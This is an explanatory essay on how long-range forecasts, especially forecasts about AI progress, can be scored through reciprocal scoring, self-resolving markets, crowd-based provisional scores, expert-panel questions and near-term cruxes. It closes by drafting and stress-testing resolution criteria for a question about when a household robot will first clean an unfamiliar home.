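If everyone's research is unbiased, the forecaster has no reason to expect the others' average to differ from the truth, so T and G are the same number. The forecaster's best strategy is then to report that number, however large the prize. A larger prize also gives the forecaster more reason to do research, because a better-informed estimate will tend to be closer to the average.

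### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked online volunteers ten questions about 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, and another could win them for giving forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery decided who won the prizes. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and could win prizes for accuracy.

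The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of best estimate | Error of whole distribution | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

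People paid for matching the panel made best estimates about as good as those of people paid for accuracy, and clearly better than the lottery group's. But the panel-matching group's full distributions were slightly worse than the accuracy group's (p = 0.03).

The prize apparently worked by making people try harder, not because they knew what the panel would say. For example, the superforecasters' median estimate for the number of earthquakes on 30 June was 180. People trying to match them estimated 133, hardly closer than the 130 from people trying to be accurate. This is encouraging, but an AI panel might be easier to imitate because many AI experts have published their timelines.

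The second experiment dealt with questions that nobody can resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about twelve experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of eleven policies or either of two policy bundles. They also made forecasts for 2021.

After two weeks without contact, the teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

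In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### When everyone is wrong together

Nobody will ever know how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented that August, but the forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' close agreement about the policies did not indicate that their forecasts of total deaths were too low.

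Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters rely on evidence that makes general AI seem ten years further away than it is, T and G will both be ten years too late, and everyone will still collect the prize because the two match.

This can matter a lot for AI. Suppose an organizer had paid people in 2022 to match the superforecasters' forecast of a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

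| Forecast | Squared distance from the superforecasters | Brier score once AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the outcome reversed the ranking. The organizer would have paid the least accurate forecasters the most, three years before anyone could tell that they were wrong.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that can be checked. They propose pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would get quick feedback on the reciprocal question, and researchers could later see how well each kind of forecast had predicted events.

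They also expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon grows, because people who will be scored within days should be more careful than people who must wait decades. To illustrate, they multiply short-term accuracy by 0.75 to the power of √(years) for ordinary forecasts, and by 0.9 to the same power for reciprocal ones. At a 25-year horizon, ordinary forecasts would keep 24% of their short-term accuracy (0.75⁵) and reciprocal forecasts 59% (0.9⁵). These numbers are guesses, and testing them at that horizon would take 25 years.

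Private information is also a problem. Someone who has found an important article in an obscure language may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't read it. The 2021 paper proposes using large teams to solve this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with secrets. An employee who knows that an AI company has an unannounced model would still score best by forecasting as if the model didn't exist.

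### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market lets traders see each other's forecasts and uses the last one as the answer. In a 2023 design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen, traders take turns changing a probability, and after each turn there is some chance that the market ends. If a trader moves the probability from q₀ to q₁ and the last forecast is r, the trader's score is

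r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

A trader who raises the probability from 30% to 50% gains 0.17 if the last forecast is 60% and loses 0.17 if it is 20%.

The last trader has seen every earlier forecast and can add new evidence, so their forecast should be better informed. A person who believes the probability is 50% should expect a better-informed, honest forecast to be 50% on average. If they expected new evidence to raise it, they should already have raised their own forecast. The formula gives a trader the best expected score for stating the average they expect, which is their honest forecast if the others are honest too. Traders can't plan to make the final move because nobody knows when the market will end. The formula isn't used to score the last few traders, because too few people come after them.

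But honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone expects the probability to stay at 30%, a trader who raises it to 50% expects to lose 0.08, even if they have excellent evidence. The last traders also need evidence of their own, because otherwise they might repeat the previous forecast. And if the last traders all share a mistaken belief about AI, the market will pay people for predicting the mistake.

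### Using today's crowd as a provisional answer

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, takes many of its questions from sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. Its original scoring method gave each forecast on an unresolved question a provisional score, equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the site's crowd forecast from the day before (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Once the question resolved, an ordinary Brier score replaced the provisional one.

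Scoring a forecast provisionally by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast works well if the crowd is right, because a forecast's expected Brier score gets worse with its squared distance from the true probability. But if the crowd says 20% when the true probability is 50%, someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect provisional score of 0, while someone who says 50% gets 0.09. The copier's forecast is worse, with an expected score at resolution of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecast.

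Karger and colleagues justify the provisional score by pointing out that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as a question nears resolution. This is a good reason to use the score a month before a deadline, but a much weaker reason when the deadline is in 2199.

Copying is also a practical problem. ForecastBench included a recent crowd forecast in the instructions for some AI models, and several of them mostly repeated it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd forecasts it was given. It submitted the same number as the crowd on 26 of 122 questions.

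*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the crowd on questions from these sites that had since resolved. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the crowd forecast, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench had also run its own models on the same questions with and without the crowd forecast. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models' median was 51.5 without the crowd forecast and 68.1 with it. Submitting the crowd forecast unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

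A crowd forecast is therefore hard to beat, and a forecaster who disagrees with it is usually wrong. But the most valuable forecasters are those who are right when they disagree with it. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters did better than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100. The difference could be luck, since it isn't statistically significant after the correction. If the advantage is real, a provisional score could have shown it only after the crowd had moved toward the superforecasters' view.

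### What will the experts say in 2030?

Instead of comparing forecasts with each other, an organizer can ask what a panel will conclude later. Murphy and colleagues did this in the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. They described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely solves difficult scientific problems.
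- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and helps scientists make rapid but incremental advances.
- **Rapid:** AI can surpass the best human workers, and can do years of research in months or even days.

They then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. That December, the Forecasting Research Institute will ask the panel, or a similar group of experts, and use the answers to resolve the question. The average forecast was 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid".

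The report's first version wrongly described these figures as probabilities. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, but the experts had predicted how many people would choose that answer.

titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the difference with an example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to call it rapid. If it doesn't, 13 will still call it rapid, because people interpret the descriptions differently or misjudge the evidence. The number the expert should expect is

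0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3,

or 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 panelists, or 35%, which would be right if the second number were 11 instead of 13.) An expert who gives the best possible answer to the survey question would therefore say 37%, although they believe the probability is 23%.

The average is the best answer only because the institute scores this question by squared error. If it scored it by absolute error, the best answer would be 13 panelists, the number in the more likely case.

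The same calculation can be run backward. If a share h of the panel would say "rapid" when progress was rapid, and a share l would say so when it wasn't, an expert who predicts a share s must believe the probability of rapid progress is

(s − l) / (h − l).

The survey's 23% could then reflect very different beliefs, depending on what the experts think of the panel:

| Say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Say "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
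|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | About 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

The first version of the report would have been correct only if the experts expected a panel to make no mistakes, or to make mistakes that happened to cancel out.

A question about the panel's most common answer would have caused the same problem. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks "rapid" will be the most common answer 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The expert should then answer 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. Even if the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the expert should answer 28%.

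Some experts probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If some people gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the panel's answers, no formula can recover what the average expert believed.

After the criticism, the researchers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But they defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct question might never have an answer that could be used for scoring, while a survey of the panel will produce one.

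Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the question separates an expert's own view from the view they expect the panel to take. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about how everyone else will answer. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. An expert who predicts 50% may be unsure about AI progress and trust the panel completely, or may think the panelists will answer at random.

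Karger added that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. Still, the affected question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and readers often quote a single figure from a long report.

titotal suggested asking for the expert's own probability as well as a prediction about the panel. The institute could score the prediction in 2030, and readers would have the probability now. If the experts also said how many panelists would recognize rapid progress when it happened, and how many would see it when it hadn't, anyone could check whether their answers fit together. In a later survey, the institute asked the panel for timelines to a rapid-progress scenario, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

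The 2030 survey will show which forecasters best predicted the panel's answers. Those answers may also be good evidence about AI, since the panelists will have seen the systems for themselves. But if the panelists overlook what the best systems can do, the forecasters who predicted that mistake will score best.

### Do good short-term forecasters know more about the long term?

Another option is to score forecasters on questions that resolve soon, then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who score best. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly a test of this idea. Its 169 participants forecast on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century or beyond.

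By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
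| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had expected too much of some other technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast progress would have helped a forecaster on the AI questions and hurt them on the hydrogen question, so overall accuracy may be a poor guide to whom to trust on AI.

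Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit those methods. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters didn't consistently expect more or less danger than the least accurate ones, so short-term scores were little help in choosing between the long-term estimates.

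This shows only that skilled and unskilled forecasters had similar views about risk, without proving that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting. The skilled ones might still be better at forecasting other events by 2100. The 38 questions are also a small test, since several are about the same surge in AI progress, and they weren't chosen for how much their answers would reveal about the long term. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including the one with the first deadline for Bostrom's judgment about AGI.

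### Finding near-term questions that matter

Forecasters can look for near-term questions that reveal a lot about the distant future, even if most do not. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose doing this with a conditional tree, which starts with a question that will resolve fairly soon and branches according to the answer. Forecasters then estimate how likely a later event would be on each branch.

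In one invented example, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, forecasters see a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. If it doesn't, they see a 10% chance. If the first question were instead whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, forecasters would see a 15% chance of that much growth either way, so learning the baseball result wouldn't change their forecast.

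Karger and colleagues measure the usefulness of a first question with an evidence ratio:

(difference between the average forecasts on the two branches) / (average spread of forecasts within a branch).

The denominator includes a small constant so that it can't be zero. If the forecasts within each branch have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the programming question scores 35/10 = 3.5 and the baseball question scores 0. A high ratio means the answer would change people's minds a lot and they largely agree on how.

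A crux is a near-term question whose answer would change the views of people who disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2040 and another gives it 20%. A possible crux for them is whether AI will be able to complete month-long programming projects by 2029.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI before 2040, now | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
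| Chance that AI will complete the projects | 70% | 20% | |
| General AI before 2040, if it does | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| General AI before 2040, if it doesn't | 52% | 10% | 42 points |

Each person's numbers are consistent, since 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 52 = 80 for the first and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 for the second. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average, but each expects the result to move the other's forecast closer to their own. In this case, the gap between their forecasts narrows whatever the result.

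Near-term questions whose answers would substantially change long-range forecasts are hard to find. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds, but neither moved much toward the other during the study. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Most of their disagreement was apparently about things that no result before 2030 was likely to settle.

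That study was about catastrophe. People who disagree about when AI will reach a particular capability may find better cruxes, because earlier systems give more direct evidence about later systems' capabilities than about catastrophe. But the value of a crux depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. If AI completes the month-long projects in 2029, the second forecaster will raise their probability of general AI before 2040 to 60%. The following decade will give some evidence about whether they should have raised it that far, or further, but a single outcome can't show that 60% was the right number. Checking that would take the outcomes of many such forecasts.

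## How could a question about 2060 be written?

Metaculus asks, "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" In late 2025, its 53 forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 and a 25% chance of a date after June 2038. These figures appear beside a different Metaculus question, *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing diapers. The title alone doesn't specify how many chores a robot must do to be "general", how often it can fail and still be "reliable", or whether "developed" means built or sold.

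Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is a yes/no question with a 2030 deadline and more than 400 words of criteria. The robot must do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. It may take up to five times as long as a person and fail up to 5% of the time. Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies must support the claim that a robot meets the criteria, and the market's creator decides how the question resolves.

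These criteria still leave gaps. A robot that was perfect at cleaning, laundry, dishes and cooking wouldn't qualify unless it could also look after plants or pets. The criteria don't specify how many chores or homes to test, or require the homes to be new to the robot. The number of chores matters because a robot with a 5% failure rate would complete five without a failure only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Traders argued about whether laundry had to include ironing and whether the robot had to be on sale. One proposed a price limit, but another replied that criteria shouldn't change once people have bet.

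### A draft, clause by clause

An author could ask, "When will a robot first do a morning's ordinary housework in a home it has not seen before?" The question would open on 1 January 2027, and its range would run to the end of 2060, with an open upper end for later dates. Metaculus already has a robot question with a similar time span, *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022), which closes on 1 January 2060.

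The criteria start with the task and the pass mark:

> A robot passes if it succeeds in at least 18 of 20 homes. In each home, the tester picks five jobs at random from this list: clean the floors, clean a bathroom, clean the kitchen, wash the dishes and put them away, wash and fold laundry, tidy a room, change the beds, take out the trash. The five jobs should add up to about three hours' work for an adult. To succeed, the robot must finish all five within nine hours, each well enough that a household would accept the work from a paid cleaner.

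The list leaves out childcare because one hard item can delay the whole answer. Metaculus' forecasters expected a robot that can change diapers to go on sale in July 2041, nine years after their date for a household robot. The list also omits cooking. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that cooking had the widest gap between what robots had demonstrated and the full task.

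Drawing the jobs by lot makes it harder to train a system for them in advance. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges, 11 of which one company completed within months. But Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these challenges at only about 52%, after the company trained its system on data collected for those tasks.

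They also found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and argued that a household robot five times slower than a person could still be useful if it worked while its owner was out. At that speed, a three-hour job would take 15 hours, which is longer than most people are away, so the draft allows nine hours.

Twenty homes are enough to exclude most unreliable robots:

| Chance of success in each home | Chance of passing the test |
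|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The next clause defines an unfamiliar home:

> The robot must be new to each home, and its developer must not have prepared it specifically for that home. The purpose is to test whether the robot can cope with unfamiliar surroundings, and any equally good safeguard may replace these requirements.

In early 2026, Rivière and Denain found good evidence that robots could transfer their skills to unseen homes for laundry and tidying, but found no good evidence of this for other tasks. The clause about unseen homes includes its purpose because its wording may become as outdated as the SAT limit in Anthony's question. By 2050, scans of most homes might be online, and a developer might be unable to prove that its training data contained none of them.

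> A resident may give instructions at the start and answer questions that a new cleaner might ask. Nobody may control the robot, correct its work or choose its next action, either in the home or remotely. The robot may use software that runs elsewhere.

Companies already offer household robots that depend on remote control. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot. Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop* reports that the launch video had nearly 30 million views, but a journalist who tried the robot found that a person was controlling it. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau Robotics cleans homes in the city for $30 an hour, with a person steering each robot from a central location. The criteria for Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*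 already banned remote control, so the question's creator could rule within days that NEO didn't qualify.

> The tester must have no financial interest in the result, announce the test before it starts, and publish a report that covers all 20 homes and explains how the tester ruled out remote control.

The BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* notes that promotional videos for NEO and another robot, Eggie, don't show the human operators. A Manifold trader pointed out that a company can also arrange the room for a video, train the robot for that room and film several takes. The advance announcement stops developers from hiding failed tests. This matters because a robot that succeeds in 80% of homes has a 21% chance of passing one test, but a 68% chance of passing at least one of five.

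> The deciders may accept a different test if it is at least as hard and as well checked as the original. If a source disappears, they may use an archived copy or an equivalent source.

Few testers will follow a procedure that a forecaster wrote in 2027, so a question about 2060 could also accept similar tests. Barnett's question about general AI does this for its model car task, accepting "a sufficiently similar demonstration", according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

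> Every January, the deciders have a reviewer search for possible passes and publish a dated note, even if there is nothing to report. The reviewer also saves the question, the notes and all forecasts in two public archives that the platform does not run.

Without a review, a question can go unresolved for years. Metaculus' *If you fall and can't get up* asked when a computer would notice someone who had fallen at home. The median forecast was February 2020, but in December 2024 the question was closed and still unresolved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has used a better system since 2018. Each year he adds dated comments beside his original predictions, which he leaves unedited. But he now plans to return to each prediction only when its date arrives.

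> Three people with no financial interest in robots decide by majority vote. Each names a successor in advance. If a seat becomes empty and there is no successor, the other deciders fill it. If all three seats are empty, the platform fills them. The deciders may correct a ruling if the evidence behind it proves false.

Brooks limited his predictions to 2050 partly because he would be 95 by then and might be too tired to argue about them. A single judge can become unavailable much sooner. The creator of a Manifold question about whether a robot that does the dishes and other chores would be on sale by the end of 2025 had been inactive for eight months when traders asked the site's moderators to rule on it.

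> The answer is the first day anyone publicly showed or described the robot, in the version that passed, doing this kind of work by itself. If nobody did so before the tester's report, the answer is the date of the report. Any date before 2027 counts as 1 January 2027.

This is the disclosure date. Referring to a version prevents a company from claiming the date of an early model that couldn't have passed.

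> Forecasting closes at the end of 2060. If a robot passes earlier, forecasts count until the day before the decisive evidence becomes public. The platform averages scores over the whole planned period, scoring the time after that cutoff as zero.

Forecasts made between a company's announcement and the test therefore count whether the robot passes or fails. The last clause deals with the end of the range:

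> Testers have until the end of 2061 to report on robots demonstrated by the end of 2060. If no test qualifies, the answer is "later than 2060".

The extra year gives testers time to check a robot that appears in the final months.

### Five histories

**A company video.** In March 2029, a company posts an uncut video of its robot cleaning three homes and reports a 97% success rate in 200 more. No outsider has tested the robot, so the deciders leave the question open, and the reviewer records the claim the following January. If the same version passes an independent test in October 2030, the answer becomes the day of the video. If the company has replaced the software by then, the answer is the day someone first showed the new version doing the work.

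A pass may be found late. For example, a university might publish a report in Korean in February 2034 on a robot that succeeded in 19 of 20 homes. If the reviewer misses it in January 2035 and a forecaster finds it a year later, the deciders record the report's date as the date of the pass, assuming nobody had shown that version earlier. Forecasts made in the 23 months between the report and its discovery do not count. One small drawback of this rule is that a forecaster who suspects an unnoticed pass does best to ignore the suspicion, because the forecast won't count if the suspicion is right.

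A consumer magazine might report in 2030 that a robot succeeded in 19 of 20 homes. The robot's records show that remote operators took over in six of those 19, usually for a minute or two to free a stuck arm. Those six don't count, so the robot has only 13 successes and fails. If the company had hidden the operators and the deciders had already accepted the result, the deciders could reverse their ruling and reopen the question.

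**The platform shuts down in 2041.** The three deciders don't work for the platform, so they continue their yearly reviews. Nobody can enter a new forecast, but if a robot passes in 2048, anyone can calculate the scores from the archived forecasts and the published formula. This works only if the platform agrees at the start to release individual forecasts, perhaps under pseudonyms. The succession clause is weaker because the platform can no longer fill the seats if all three become empty.

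Suppose that by 2045, robots clean tens of millions of homes, but nobody runs a 20-home test. No university will pay to test something everyone can already see, and companies have no reason to ask for a test. In January 2062, the deciders would have to record "later than 2060", which would be plainly wrong.

The Manifold question *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* parodies this kind of failure. It asks whether anyone will document a human entering an unfamiliar house and making coffee before 2040. The criteria require a public report on the human's "design, capabilities, and performance". Traders gave this a 76% chance.

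Only the draft's clause about missing tests fails. It would also distort forecasts long before 2062, because people who expected nobody to run a test would shift probability to dates after 2060 even if they expected capable robots by 2035.

### Repairing the draft

The author could ask the deciders to run the test themselves, since such common robots would be easy to borrow. But a test in 2045 wouldn't show what robots could do in 2038. A better repair is to accept common use as evidence:

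> If no robot has passed a qualifying test, the deciders may rely on official statistics or independent surveys showing that robots do most of the jobs on the list, without human control, in at least one million homes. The answer is then the day a company first offered the public a robot that could do this.

The deciders now record "later than 2060" only if neither route gives an earlier date.

The clause counts homes because sales are weak evidence of what robots can do. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) asks about sales of robots for domestic tasks, and its forecasters expected about 3.5 million to be sold before 2031. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make a million in 2028, though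 Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a very small number. Many of those robots could be remote-controlled or never leave a factory.

People might not know whether someone was steering their household robot remotely, but large-scale remote control would be hard to hide. If a million homes each had nine hours of cleaning a week and every robot needed its own operator, the companies would need about 225,000 operators working 40 hours a week.

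Suppose a capable robot goes on sale in May 2038 and a survey in autumn 2042 finds such robots in 1.3 million homes. The deciders then record the May 2038 sale date. Forecasters can move their curves to that date and collect easy points until the survey appears more than four years later, a wait of about 13% of the planned period. This is acceptable because it avoids a false answer. The fix is incomplete near the end of the range, because a robot first sold in 2058 might not reach a million homes before the deciders have to rule.

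### Is the question now too long?

With the repair, the criteria are about 520 words long. Some forecasters will read only the title and give a date that is too early, because the title suggests that one success in one home is enough. Even careful readers may disagree about the criteria, as traders did on Manifold's question about a household robot.

Long criteria can also fail to match what people care about. A robot would fail the test if it needed a week to learn its owner's home or often called a human for a minute's help, even though it might save the household hours of work every week. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan requests help when it can't handle an item, but Rivière and Denain still count it as a working commercial system.

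A short question avoids some of this. Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* adds only "in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030", and most people would understand it. In July 2025 its 302 forecasters had a median of 26% and a mean of 33.5%. The title alone doesn't settle how good a "competent" cook must be, so some of their disagreement may have been about the meaning of the word. *Long list of AI questions* uses a resolution council to make many loosely worded questions answerable, provided the council is willing to do the work. The household question could likewise be one sentence followed by the names of three judges. They could easily resolve it if everyone owned such a robot, but in a less clear case the answer would depend on the standards of their successors, who might still be children when a forecaster in 2027 has to guess those standards.

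The long version is better for a question that may outlast its first judges, but it should open with its purpose:

> This question is about when a household could first let in an unfamiliar robot, tell it what to do and come home to find the housework done. If a clause below is unclear, the deciders should interpret it in line with this purpose.

The author can then shorten the rest. The clauses on remote control, independent testing and successors should stay because they address problems that real robot questions have had. The exact list of eight jobs is easier to give up. Replacing it with "five common household jobs, drawn by lot" would leave the deciders more to judge, but it would let them drop a chore that nobody does by 2055.
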